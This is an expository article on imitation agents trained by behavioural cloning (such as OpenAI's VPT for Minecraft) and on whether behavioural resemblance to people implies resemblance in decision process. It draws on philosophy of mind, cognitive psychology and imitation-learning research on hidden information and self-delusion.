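# Imitation agents that act like people: resemblance in behaviour and resemblance in decision process

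## Imitation agents and two ways of being human-like

An imitation agent is a computer system that learns to act from records of what people did, such as chess games, footage from a car together with the driver's steering, or video of people playing a computer game. Engineers adjust the system until, given a recorded situation, it produces the action the person took, and then they let it act on its own. Researchers have built such agents for drones, cars, board games and video games, and more recently for ordinary work at a computer.

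An agent that learned from people can be human-like in two ways. It has behavioural resemblance when its actions agree with theirs, either case by case or in overall statistics. It has process resemblance when it also arrives at those actions roughly as a person does, taking in the same information in the same way and using a similar computation. An agent can have strong behavioural resemblance and little process resemblance, since different processes can produce the same actions.

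### Behavioural cloning

Imitation agents learn from demonstration data, a list of pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, where $o_i$ is an observation (such as a video frame or a chess position) and $a_i$ is the action a person took at that moment. The observation contains only what was recorded, which may differ from what the person noticed, remembered or thought about.

Engineers use these pairs to train a policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions. In current agents, the policy is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. The network outputs probabilities because people in the same situation do different things. To act, the agent usually draws one action at random according to those probabilities.

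Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train a policy. It is supervised learning: show the network a recorded observation, check how much probability it gives to the recorded action, and nudge the weights so that it gives more. Over the whole dataset this amounts to

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to the person's action. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, and it makes confident mistakes expensive. Giving the recorded action a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. In a game the agent needs some memory, so the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, with all earlier observations as input. Later ones have to stay out, because an agent in the middle of a game has no access to the future. The sum has no term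 for the person's reasons.

### Video PreTraining

Minecraft is a game of blocks in which players chop wood, make tools and dig for rarer materials. In 2022, OpenAI used behavioural cloning to train a policy to play it, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in detail. The internet holds a huge amount of Minecraft video, but almost none of it comes with a log of the keys the player pressed, so it is, in OpenAI's words, "a record of what happened but not precisely how it was achieved".

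So the team first trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from a stretch of video which keys and mouse movements produced it. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by contractors, recorded as both video and inputs. Inferring an action is much easier than choosing one, because the network also receives the frames that come after. For example, if a block crumbles a moment later, the player was holding down the attack button. On recordings from the same source that the team had kept out of training, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

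The second step was cloning. The team collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered out clips with logos, webcam pictures or the wrong game mode, and labelled the remaining 70,000 hours or so with the inverse dynamics model. They then trained a policy with half a billion weights on the labelled video. It learned to chop trees, swim, hunt animals and eat the meat, but it was not a very good copy of a skilled player. The contractors made an average of 5.44 crafting tables (the workbench that unlocks most tools) in an hour, while the clone made 0.19. Part of that gap may come from the contractors not being the people in the videos.

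In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the program played the game itself and received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The team used a smaller network, with about 248 million weights, and started from a version of the clone that they had further trained on videos of early play. The agent played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the cloned policy, and without the penalty it got stuck early in the sequence. The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. "VPT" can mean either the clone or this later agent, but only the clone is strictly an imitation agent, because the later one also learned from reward.

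Either way, the policy receives only the screen image, at 128 by 128 pixels. It acts 20 times a second with the same keys and mouse movements that people use, except for free typing. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which studies the inner workings of the reward-trained network, puts the network's memory at 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, for a task that takes it three to ten minutes.

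Others have taken VPT's approach further in the four years since it appeared. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, cloned one policy from 40,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games, getting the button presses from the controller display that some streamers show on screen. According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained its agent for general computer use on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings, labelled much as VPT's were, and gave it a memory of nearly two hours, compared with VPT's six seconds.

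### Measuring behavioural resemblance

The simplest measure is the rate of matching moves, which is how often the agent's most probable action in held-out data is the one the person took. This rate is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high. In VPT's recordings, the most common human action was to do nothing, in 35% of frames, so a program that always did nothing would match people that often.

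Held-out log-likelihood is the training objective averaged over records the agent has not seen, and it uses the whole set of probabilities. Suppose players who reach a fork go left half the time and right half the time. One agent gives "left" a probability of 0.99, and another gives each side 0.5. Both match about half of the recorded turns, but the first has an average log-likelihood of −2.31 and the second −0.69. The second agent models people's choices better, even though nobody can predict the next player's turn.

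That −0.69 is also the best score available at this fork. For a situation $o$ in which people choose according to the distribution $p$,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the people are, and no agent can remove it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ measures how far the agent's distribution of actions is from the human one, and it is zero only when the two are the same. At the fork it is 1.61 for the overconfident agent and 0 for the other. A mediocre log-likelihood on its own could therefore mean a poor agent or unpredictable people. Telling which requires many human choices in the same situation. Chess openings and psychology experiments provide these, but Minecraft generates a new world for each game, so scenes hardly ever repeat.

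It also matters whether a policy's distribution is over individual keys or combinations of keys. Baker and colleagues give the example of players who, in some state, either move forward and attack or move left and drop an item, each half the time. A policy that decides about each of the four keys separately can do no better than press each with probability one half. This matches how often players press each key, but it produces all sixteen combinations equally often, and players use only two of them. Seven times out of eight, the policy does something no player did. The team therefore switched to a policy that chooses most keys jointly.

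These measures are limited because they grade the agent one decision at a time on a history that a person created. When the agent plays by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. An early VPT clone often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, compared with 35% for human players, so the team deleted idle frames from the training data. Prediction error also didn't reliably track how well the agent played. On the contractors' recordings, it began to rise after seven passes through the training data, while the agent's results in the game did not get worse and its ability to learn from further training kept improving. Baker and colleagues complained that this loose connection between prediction error and performance slowed progress.

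Hence the interest in comparing whole trajectories. Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, recorded where a character was at each moment as it collected tokens in a maze, cut the paths into short pieces of equal length, and shifted each piece to start from the same point. That gives one collection of movements $x$ from people and another, $y$, from an agent. They compare the two by maximum mean discrepancy,

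$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $k$ is large for similar pieces. The quantity is near zero when movements from the two sources are as alike as movements from one source. To decide how near is near enough, they compute it for many random subsamples, do the same after mixing the two collections together, and report the share of mixed results that exceed a low quantile of the unmixed ones. With that quantile at 10%, two identical sources should score about 90% (a check on artificial data gave 88.5%), and the score falls towards zero as the sources diverge. So the p-value serves as a similarity score, and Colbert and Saeedi found that it lined up with people's impressions of which agents moved like humans.

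Another approach is to train a classifier to tell human trajectories from artificial ones. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* with six kinds of classifier on a large 3D game map, using 140 recordings from seven players. Their agents were very good at reaching the goal, but the classifiers could still pick them out, so success at the task did not make the movement human-like. Human judges can also watch two recordings and say which looks more human. The team used such judgments as the ground truth, and the classifiers reproduced them well for people against agents but not for finer differences between agents. Details of recording can spoil either method. The players stood still for a moment while stopping each recording by hand, so the team had to cut the last one to three seconds of every human clip to keep the pause from identifying it as human.

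### Information, perception and computation

All of these measures use the agent's output. Colbert and Saeedi's test uses only coordinates, so an agent that found the tokens by looking around and one that read their positions from the game's memory would score the same if they walked the same paths. Studying the decision process requires examining what happens between the situation and the action, and it helps to divide this into three parts.

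Imitation agents can differ from players in the information they receive. VPT's game environment logs the full contents of the inventory and other statistics, but the policy never receives them, which keeps it close to a player's position in this respect. In other ways it has less information than a player, because it gets no sound and lacks a player's memory of where the house is or why they went underground. Magne and colleagues restricted NitroGen further, to a single frame, after finding no benefit from more.

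Perception covers the form in which information reaches the agent and what the agent can make out in it. VPT used frames of 128 by 128 pixels because that was the smallest size at which the game's menus were still legible, whereas the contractors played in a window 1,280 pixels wide. The same fact can also arrive in different forms. In the study by Devlin and colleagues, one reinforcement-learning agent received the direction and distance of its goal as numbers. The human players got the goal from a small map on the screen and had to work out how it related to the buildings in front of them.

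Computation turns the perceived information into an action. VPT's network does the same amount of calculation for every frame, twenty times a second, whether or not the next step is obvious, while a person can stop and think. Some of the idle frames in the recordings presumably came from people doing that, but they were removed from the training data.

An agent may resemble people in one of these parts and not in another, so calling its whole process human-like or not is not very informative. A useful comparison also needs a stated level of detail. "It saw a tree, and it needed wood" might be a fair account of both a player and a policy, while a description in terms of neurons or network weights will fit only one of them. Even two human players don't think exactly alike.

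With that in hand, "is the agent human-like?" breaks up into three questions:

1. Does it act like a person, in the situations where we have records of people?
2. Does it do so for the same reasons, that is, from similar information, perception and computation at some stated level of detail?
3. Would it go on acting like a person in situations unlike those it was trained on?

The measures above answer the first question. Many published tests of generalization, meaning what a policy does outside the situations it was trained on, measure competence, though they often sound like answers to the third question. When Magne and colleagues kept one game out of NitroGen's training and then gave the agent a limited amount of practice data from it, the agent completed up to 52% more tasks, in relative terms, than a network trained from scratch. This shows that something useful carried over from the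 earlier training. Finding out whether the agent plays the new game as a person would requires recordings of people playing it.

The second and third questions are connected, because an agent that acts for the same reasons as a person has a good chance of acting like that person in unfamiliar situations. The connection is not strict, since an agent that relies on a different cue from the one people use will still act as they do in new situations where the two cues occur together.

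## Why the same behaviour can come from different processes

An agent that acts like people but follows a different cue is a mild case of the same behaviour coming from a different process. Philosophers and psychologists argued about this possibility long before researchers trained networks on Minecraft videos. In the extreme case, a machine acts exactly like a person in every situation, but nothing inside it resembles thinking.

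### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that takes the Turing test by looking up its replies. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations are possible, so a very large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine picks a stored conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

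Block describes a machine whose replies make sense whatever the judge types, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using a trick he found in a comic book. Jones plays white against one and black against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to the other.

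Simpler programs also fool people. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an imitation psychiatrist that picked out key words such as "father" and returned stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But anyone who set out to test that program could soon expose it. The same testing wouldn't expose the lookup table, because it has a sensible answer to everything the judge might type. Block needs this for the doctrine he calls psychologism, which holds that two systems could agree in all their actual and potential behaviour and still only one of them be intelligent, because the processing behind that behaviour differs.

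The table is also a perfect imitation agent. Block suggests that the programmers imitate one person, his Aunt Bertha, and supposes that they can work out exactly what she would say from a psychological theory of her. The table is then a list of pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, like the data for behavioural cloning, except that it has an entry for every possible history of observations. It behaves exactly as Aunt Bertha would, although its decision process has almost nothing in common with hers.

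Block's lookup table would be too large to build. If we guess, somewhat arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and that an hour has room for about a hundred of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence: that it consists in the capacity to respond sensibly. This seems right, but a table that is only logically possible is a poor model of any real agent. VPT's 70,000 hours of training video, at 20 decisions a second, contain about five billion decisions, too many for the clone's half a billion weights to store an entry for each. Even a complete record would not help much in a game where scenes hardly ever repeat, so a clone that copes with new scenes must compute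 its actions somehow. Block's example still shows that acting like a person does not guarantee that the clone computes its actions as a person does.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's argument, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows this. If that is correct, the table is not an example of identical behaviour, and the argument needs a different one.

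### Levels of description and two kinds of equivalence

Actual agents fall somewhere between a lookup table and a duplicate of Aunt Bertha. To say where, cognitive scientists often use three levels of description that David Marr, who studied vision, set out in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents things and what steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A calculator chip and a child with a pencil compute the same sums, but the chip works in binary with transistors and the child works in decimal with neurons, so they match only at the computational level. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, finds the scheme promising but misleading. One difficulty is that "the algorithm" can mean a broad plan or every small step.

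The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, works with a related distinction. Two theories of a person are weakly equivalent if they describe different mechanisms that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence requires the same algorithm as well. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives an exact version. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and, in any system that can run both,

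1. every intermediate state $S_i$ of the one has exactly one counterpart $f(S_i)$ in the other, and
2. whenever the one goes from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the other goes from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$.

He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126. The formula

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

fits these answers, and it goes on to predict 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. But a program that finishes by adding $(2n - n)$ instead of $n$ gives the same answer for every number and takes a needless extra step on the way. Flanagan was willing to let both formulas count as explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the states the computer passes through, so at most one of them is true of it.

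Someone who had tried only the numbers 1 to 5 would probably have settled on a much simpler rule, "repeat the input", which is right for all five and fails at 6. The two formulas agree on every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can separate them, but "repeat the input" agrees with them only on the numbers tried. Pylyshyn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with the observation that theories people call equivalent usually agree in this second way, on only some of the evidence. Similarly, an imitation agent that works differently from a person might match the person's behaviour on every input or only on some, and a high score on held-out data does not show which.

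### Pictures or propositions

In the 1970s, psychologists argued about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as propositions, meaning abstract descriptions that can be true or false. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued, and offered a proof, that no amount of behavioural data could settle the question because both accounts could predict the same behaviour.

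Break a person's response into three operations. An encoding $E$ turns the stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a transformation $T$ turns this into another representation, and a decoding $D$ turns the result into a response, so that the response is $D(T(E(S)))$. Now take a rival theory with another format, and suppose that some function $f$ translates each representation of the original theory into its own distinct counterpart in the new format, and that a computer could translate it back. Define the rival's operations as

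$$E^* = f E, \qquad T^* = f\,T f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D f^{-1}.$$

Then

$$D^* T^* E^* = D f^{-1} f\, T f^{-1} f E = D\,T E,$$

because each $f^{-1}$ cancels the $f$ next to it. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also goes through the same number of steps, so if each step takes as long as its counterpart, the reaction times agree too. There is a catch, since the rival's transformation may have to translate back, do the original work and translate again, all in the time the original needs for the work alone. Anderson replies that nobody knows enough about the brain to exclude the faster speed, and that a simpler version of $T^*$ usually turns up anyway.

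Anderson's example is an experiment that Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard published in 1973, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the person holds a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. A greater tilt takes more steps and so more time. On the propositional theory, the person holds a description that lists the letter's strokes, their lengths, the angles at which they meet, and their directions from the letter's axis. Rotation changes only the directions. If the person changes these in small steps, at the same pace as the grid turns in the picture theory, both theories predict the same responses and response times. Anderson considers changing a number slowly no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

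The proof requires what he calls the preservation of internal distinctions, meaning that the translation must not lose any information. A theory on which people remember only a letter's name cannot mimic one on which they also remember its tilt. So the theorem covers rival theories that represent the same information in different forms, but not an agent that lacks information the person had.

Critics responded quickly. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support the conclusions. He counted five fallacies, including the claims that behavioural data cannot tell rival models apart and that a propositional model deserves equal credit because someone can make it fit the data. Pylyshyn published a critique in 1979 and returned to the subject in the 1988 talk. If two theories predict the same responses at the same times, but one gets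 the times from an equation added for that purpose and the other from the number of operations, any working psychologist would prefer the second. Pylyshyn also insists that a claim about how the mind works can be well defined, and true or false, even when nobody yet knows how to test it.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Anderson also allows evidence beyond fit to the data, namely parsimony, physiology and efficiency. Cooper's results seemed to show that matching pictures takes no longer as the pictures get more complicated, whereas matching verbal material does. A theory with one propositional format for both could reproduce this, but only by supposing that the mind has a fast way of matching and doesn't use it for verbal material, which he finds outrageously inefficient. But parsimony favours a single format, and he distrusts these criteria enough to conclude that only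 decisive physiological data could establish what the format is. He thinks psychologists should build any model that accounts for the known facts, since an experiment that refutes it also refutes every model that mimics it.

Engineers can read every weight and intermediate number in an imitation agent's network, which gives them half of the physiological evidence needed to compare the agent with a person. They still have to work out what those numbers represent, and the evidence about the person is as hard to get as before. Buller reaches a similar view about people by considering response times. He argues that these could help to choose between programs only if each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state, so research on mental procedures has to go together with research on the brain.

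### One at a time or all at once

When two processes would produce the same behaviour, it is risky to assume that people use the more efficient one. Buller cites a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer in proportion to the length of the list, and the digit's position in the list made no difference. The usual interpretation is that people check the remembered digits one by one and continue to the end even after finding a match, which is inefficient.

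The "one after another" part of this reading doesn't follow from the times. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that a process that checks all the digits at once can produce exactly the same ones, and Anderson cites this as a companion to his own result. The mathematics is short. Let the time to check one digit be random, with an exponential distribution of rate $v$. This means that, as long as the check is unfinished, the chance that it finishes in the next tiny interval $dt$ is $v\,dt$, however long it has already taken. If a person checks $n$ digits in sequence, the total time is the sum of $n$ independent waits of this kind. Its probability density is

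$$g_n(t) = \frac{v^n t^{\,n-1} e^{-vt}}{(n-1)!},$$

and its average is $n/v$.

Now let the person check all the digits simultaneously, with a fixed total capacity $v$ shared equally among those still unfinished. While $k$ digits remain, each has rate $v/k$. The chance that one of them finishes in the next $dt$ is therefore

$$k \cdot \frac{v}{k}\,dt = v\,dt,$$

which is just what it was in the sequential case. When a digit is done, the others take over its share, so the total rate is still $v$ and the next wait has the same distribution again. After $n$ completions the total is the sum of $n$ independent waits at rate $v$. The density is $g_n(t)$, for every list length and every $t$. If the sequential checker takes the digits in random order, then the order in which the digits finish has the same distribution as well, because in both processes each unfinished digit is equally likely to be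 next.

With $v$ at 25 digits a second, checking a list of six takes 240 milliseconds on average, whether the mind checks the digits one at a time or all at once with a shared capacity. Results like Sternberg's count against a simultaneous check in which every digit keeps its own rate of 25 a second regardless of the list's length. That process would need only $40 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16) = 98$ milliseconds on average for six digits, and its times would rise less and less steeply as the list grew. Response times are therefore evidence about process only when combined with assumptions about how the mind divides its capacity. Experiments that slow down one item at a time can test some of those assumptions.

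A network such as VPT's processes a whole frame at once, whereas a player's eyes move from place to place. Townsend's case shows that such a difference need not appear in the outputs.

### What the player wants

Different explanations of what a person wants can also fit the same behaviour. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. The paper models an agent as a reward function $R$, which assigns a value to what happens, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

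Suppose $\pi$ is the policy of a Minecraft player who chops down trees at every opportunity. At least three pairs produce it:

- a rational planner with reward $R$, so the player likes wood and is good at getting it;
- an anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing by its own reward, with reward $-R$, so the player hates wood and is hopeless at avoiding it;
- a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, with a reward of zero everywhere, so the player wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

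More observation doesn't help, because $\pi$ already covers every situation the player could meet. Armstrong and Mindermann's main point is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The fixed rule needs a program for $\pi$ and a few more symbols. The anti-rational pair is the rational one with two changes of sign. An account that a psychologist would recognize, with human desires and mistakes listed separately, contains information that the policy alone does not, so it is likely to be longer than the fixed rule, and a preference for simplicity would, if anything, favour the wrong answers.

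In order to get an answer one has to assume something about how people plan. A popular assumption is that people are noisily rational, which for a single choice among actions $a$ means

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If $\beta$ may be any number, the pair $(\beta, R)$ and the pair $(-\beta, -R)$ give identical probabilities, since only the product matters. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive gets rid of the player who hates wood. The strength of the desire stays undetermined, because $(2\beta, R/2)$ also fits, and this model has no room for systematic errors such as always overrating danger. Another option is to study people where the reward is known, for example when they play for prize money, measure how their play falls short, and assume that they make the same kinds of mistake elsewhere. Or one can listen to them. A player who says "I misread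 the map" separates a mistake from a preference, provided that one takes the remark as a sincere report.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that observations of behaviour cannot supply them. For people, this isn't much of a problem in practice, since hardly anyone believes in the wood-hating player. But it is a problem for the claim that an imitation agent shares people's reasons, because we can't show that the agent wants things and makes mistakes as people do by assuming that it is like a person. For a clone, the fixed rule is a fair first description, because its training involved no reward. The network may still have learned to compute something like a goal, but the policy will not reveal whether it has.

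### Footsteps and shadows

Most differences between a clone and a person are probably less deep than these. An invented example shows how tests can reveal or miss them. In a shooting game, a player turns round on hearing footsteps and otherwise keeps going, and follows this rule in 95% of moments. When an enemy comes up behind, the enemy's shadow usually falls on the ground in front of the player. Shadow and footsteps are both present or both absent in 98% of moments, but the player ignores shadows.

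Train two clones. The sound clone turns when there are footsteps, and it matches the player in 95% of moments, which is the best that any clone can do. The shadow clone turns when there is a shadow. In the 98% of moments when the cues agree, it is right 95% of the time, and in the other 2% it is right only when the player slips up, which is 5% of the time:

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932.$$

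So the clones score 95% and 93.2%. If each clone also gives well-calibrated probabilities, the average log-likelihoods are about −0.20 and −0.25. A researcher who had only the shadow clone would see a high score and no sign that the clone was using the wrong cue.

In a conflict case, a moment when there are footsteps and no shadow or a shadow and no footsteps, the clones predict different actions. There the sound clone matches the player 95% of the time and the shadow clone 5% of the time. Ten thousand ordinary moments contain about 200 conflict cases, so the evidence is already in the held-out data, but the average over all moments buries it. Somebody has to think of shadows and pick those moments out. As the two cues coincide more often, even this becomes difficult:

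| Footsteps and shadow coincide | Sound clone matches | Shadow clone matches | Conflict cases in 10,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 86.0% | 1,000 |
| 98% | 95% | 93.2% | 200 |
| 99.8% | 95% | 94.8% | 20 |
| 100% | 95% | 95.0% | 0 |

When two cues always occur together, a clone that uses one and a clone that uses the other give the same probabilities in every recorded moment. No amount of held-out data from the same source can distinguish them, because the cues coincide there too. Training cannot distinguish them either, so which cue the network learns depends on something other than the players' choices. VPT received no audio, so where its human players reacted to a noise, it could learn only from on-screen cues that accompanied the noise.

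To find out, someone has to create conflict cases, such as by editing the game to play footsteps without drawing a shadow. This works because the clones use different information, not just different representations of the same information. In the terms of Anderson's proof, the shadow clone cannot completely mimic the player because its representation loses a distinction that the player's preserves.

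A conflict case tests only the explanations that somebody thought of, so a clone that passes on footsteps and shadows might still be relying on a third cue, such as the time since the last attack. The edited scene may also be strange enough to disrupt a policy that does use the sound. The 95% figure depends on the player behaving as usual when footsteps come without a shadow. Real players probably use both cues to some extent, so the researcher needs to have people play the edited game as well. The evidence gets stronger with enough different edits, and a theorem shows that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

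### How much sameness to ask for

Nobody should expect an imitation agent to share every detail of a person's decision process. Functionalism, which Hilary Putnam brought into the philosophy of mind in 1960, holds that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever the system is made of. A policy's lack of neurons therefore doesn't matter to a functionalist. Block doubts functionalism but agrees with it this far. He imagines Martians whom people trade with and whose films they enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. For example, one species might reason directly with English sentences while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. He claims only that certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, rule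 intelligence out.

Pylyshyn treats the question as a choice of grain, meaning how closely a theory's parts must correspond to parts of the system. The loosest standard requires only that a set of rules produce the right behaviour. A stricter one requires groups of rules to match real divisions in the system. If each rule must match something in the system, a theory with 40 rules and an equivalent one with 30 describe different systems. At the finest grain, even the symbols in each rule must correspond to something. Planets meet only the loosest standard, because they move in accordance with laws without using them.

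Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that models lie on a continuum from matching only behaviour to copying everything. They draw on Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Both they and Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, is too close to the behaviour-only end to count as a model of thinking.

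How finely to distinguish decision processes depends on the purpose. For someone who wants to know what an agent will do, the distinction between pictures and propositions is too fine, and Anderson has some sympathy with readers who find it almost meaningless once the operations correspond step by step. The distinction between responding to sound and responding to shadow is coarser, and it changes what the agent does. Other purposes may need finer distinctions. Block imagines a computer that produces a person's responses by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. He thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating paths and not thinking. A functionalist could well disagree, but both would expect the same behaviour from the computer. It would turn round at footsteps that came without a shadow, as the person would and the shadow clone would not.

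## Agents that know more or less than the person they copy

A clone learns only from recorded data. If players in a team game talk over headsets and the recording captures the screen but not the sound, the clone has to predict their moves without the remarks that prompted them. Other agents have more information than any player, because engineers connect them directly to the game's internal data.

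### Averaging over what the agent cannot see

Let $o$ be what the agent observes and $z$ the person's private information, meaning whatever affected the person's choice but never reached the agent. Write $h(a \mid o, z)$ for the probability that the person takes action $a$. A clone gets its best log-likelihood by matching the distribution of human actions over all the recorded moments that look like $o$, and that distribution is

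$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, h(a \mid o, z).$$

The ideal clone's policy is an average of human policies, one for each thing the person might have known, weighted by how often each occurs.

Suppose a player comes to a fork in a corridor. A crate of medicine lies at the end of one branch, and a teammate who has just been there says "left" or "right" over the headset, each equally often. The player always obeys, and the screen looks the same either way. Then

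$$\pi^*(\text{left} \mid o) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

The clone turns left exactly as often as the players do, so comparing turn frequencies shows no difference. But the players find the crate every time, while the clone finds it half the time. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases.

The clone's average log-likelihood here is −0.69, as it would be if the players chose by whim. The entropy of human actions has two parts:

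$$H(A \mid O) = H(A \mid O, Z) + I(A; Z \mid O).$$

The first part measures how unpredictable people's actions are to someone who knows everything they knew. The second, the conditional mutual information, measures how much their private information reveals about the action. The first part is 0 and the second 0.69 for players who act on a teammate's voice, and these values are swapped for players who choose on a whim. Recordings without sound show only the total, so actions that look random may have had a reason that wasn't recorded.

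*RAIL* (2026) studies how to train a well-informed "teacher" program so that a less informed "student" can copy it. It gives a condition under which the second part vanishes. The teacher's action must be independent of the teacher's own observation once we know the student's. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, the student's error can't reach zero.

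Averaging can also produce behaviour that neither an informed nor an uninformed person would show. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a row of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$, with a goal at one end and the agent in the middle. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. The student imitates the teacher but can see only $i$ squares away, so it steps left or right with probability 0.5 until an end comes into view. The average time this takes grows with the square of the distance. With $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, the student needs 81 steps on average to get within sight of an end, while walking steadily in either direction would take nine.

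A person who didn't know where the goal was would pick a side, look, and turn back if necessary. The teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses this problem by assuming a prior belief about the penalty for exploring, which lets the agent weigh searching against copying. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), engineers often let the student learn from reward after the cloning stage. That may teach the student to search, but it would be learning this from reward rather than from people.

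### Clones that misread their own actions

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a further problem, which affects clones with a memory. Suppose such a clone is predicting a recorded player at the fork. Once the player turns left, the clone can correctly infer that the teammate must have said "left" and that the crate is there. When the clone itself acts, it picks a direction at random. If it turns left, its memory holds the same history as before, so it makes the same predictions. It runs down the corridor as if the teammate had told it to, and half the time the corridor is empty.

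Ortega and colleagues use a smaller example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the location $\theta$ of the prize always opens the right box. A model of the expert that doesn't receive $\theta$ gives each box a probability of one half, which is reasonable. But if it picks box 1 and then updates by Bayes' rule as if the expert had picked it, the result is

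$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, and it would have done the same had it chosen the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Treating the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, corrects the error. An intervention is set without regard to $\theta$, so it is no evidence about $\theta$. The factor for the action drops out, and $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$.

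They also simulated five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which is best. After each play, it should update the odds that the machine it just played is the best one rather than a particular other machine, multiplying them by $0.75/0.25 = 3$ after a payout and dividing them by 3 otherwise. An imitator that mistakes its own choice for the expert's also multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. So after a play that pays nothing, its odds double when they should have fallen to a third of their previous value.

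Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays for each kind of imitator. The self-deluding imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, and in one of those it played that machine 19 times out of 20 and got five payouts. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried several machines, and by the end of each run it was playing the best one almost exclusively. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation of the odds explains the results.

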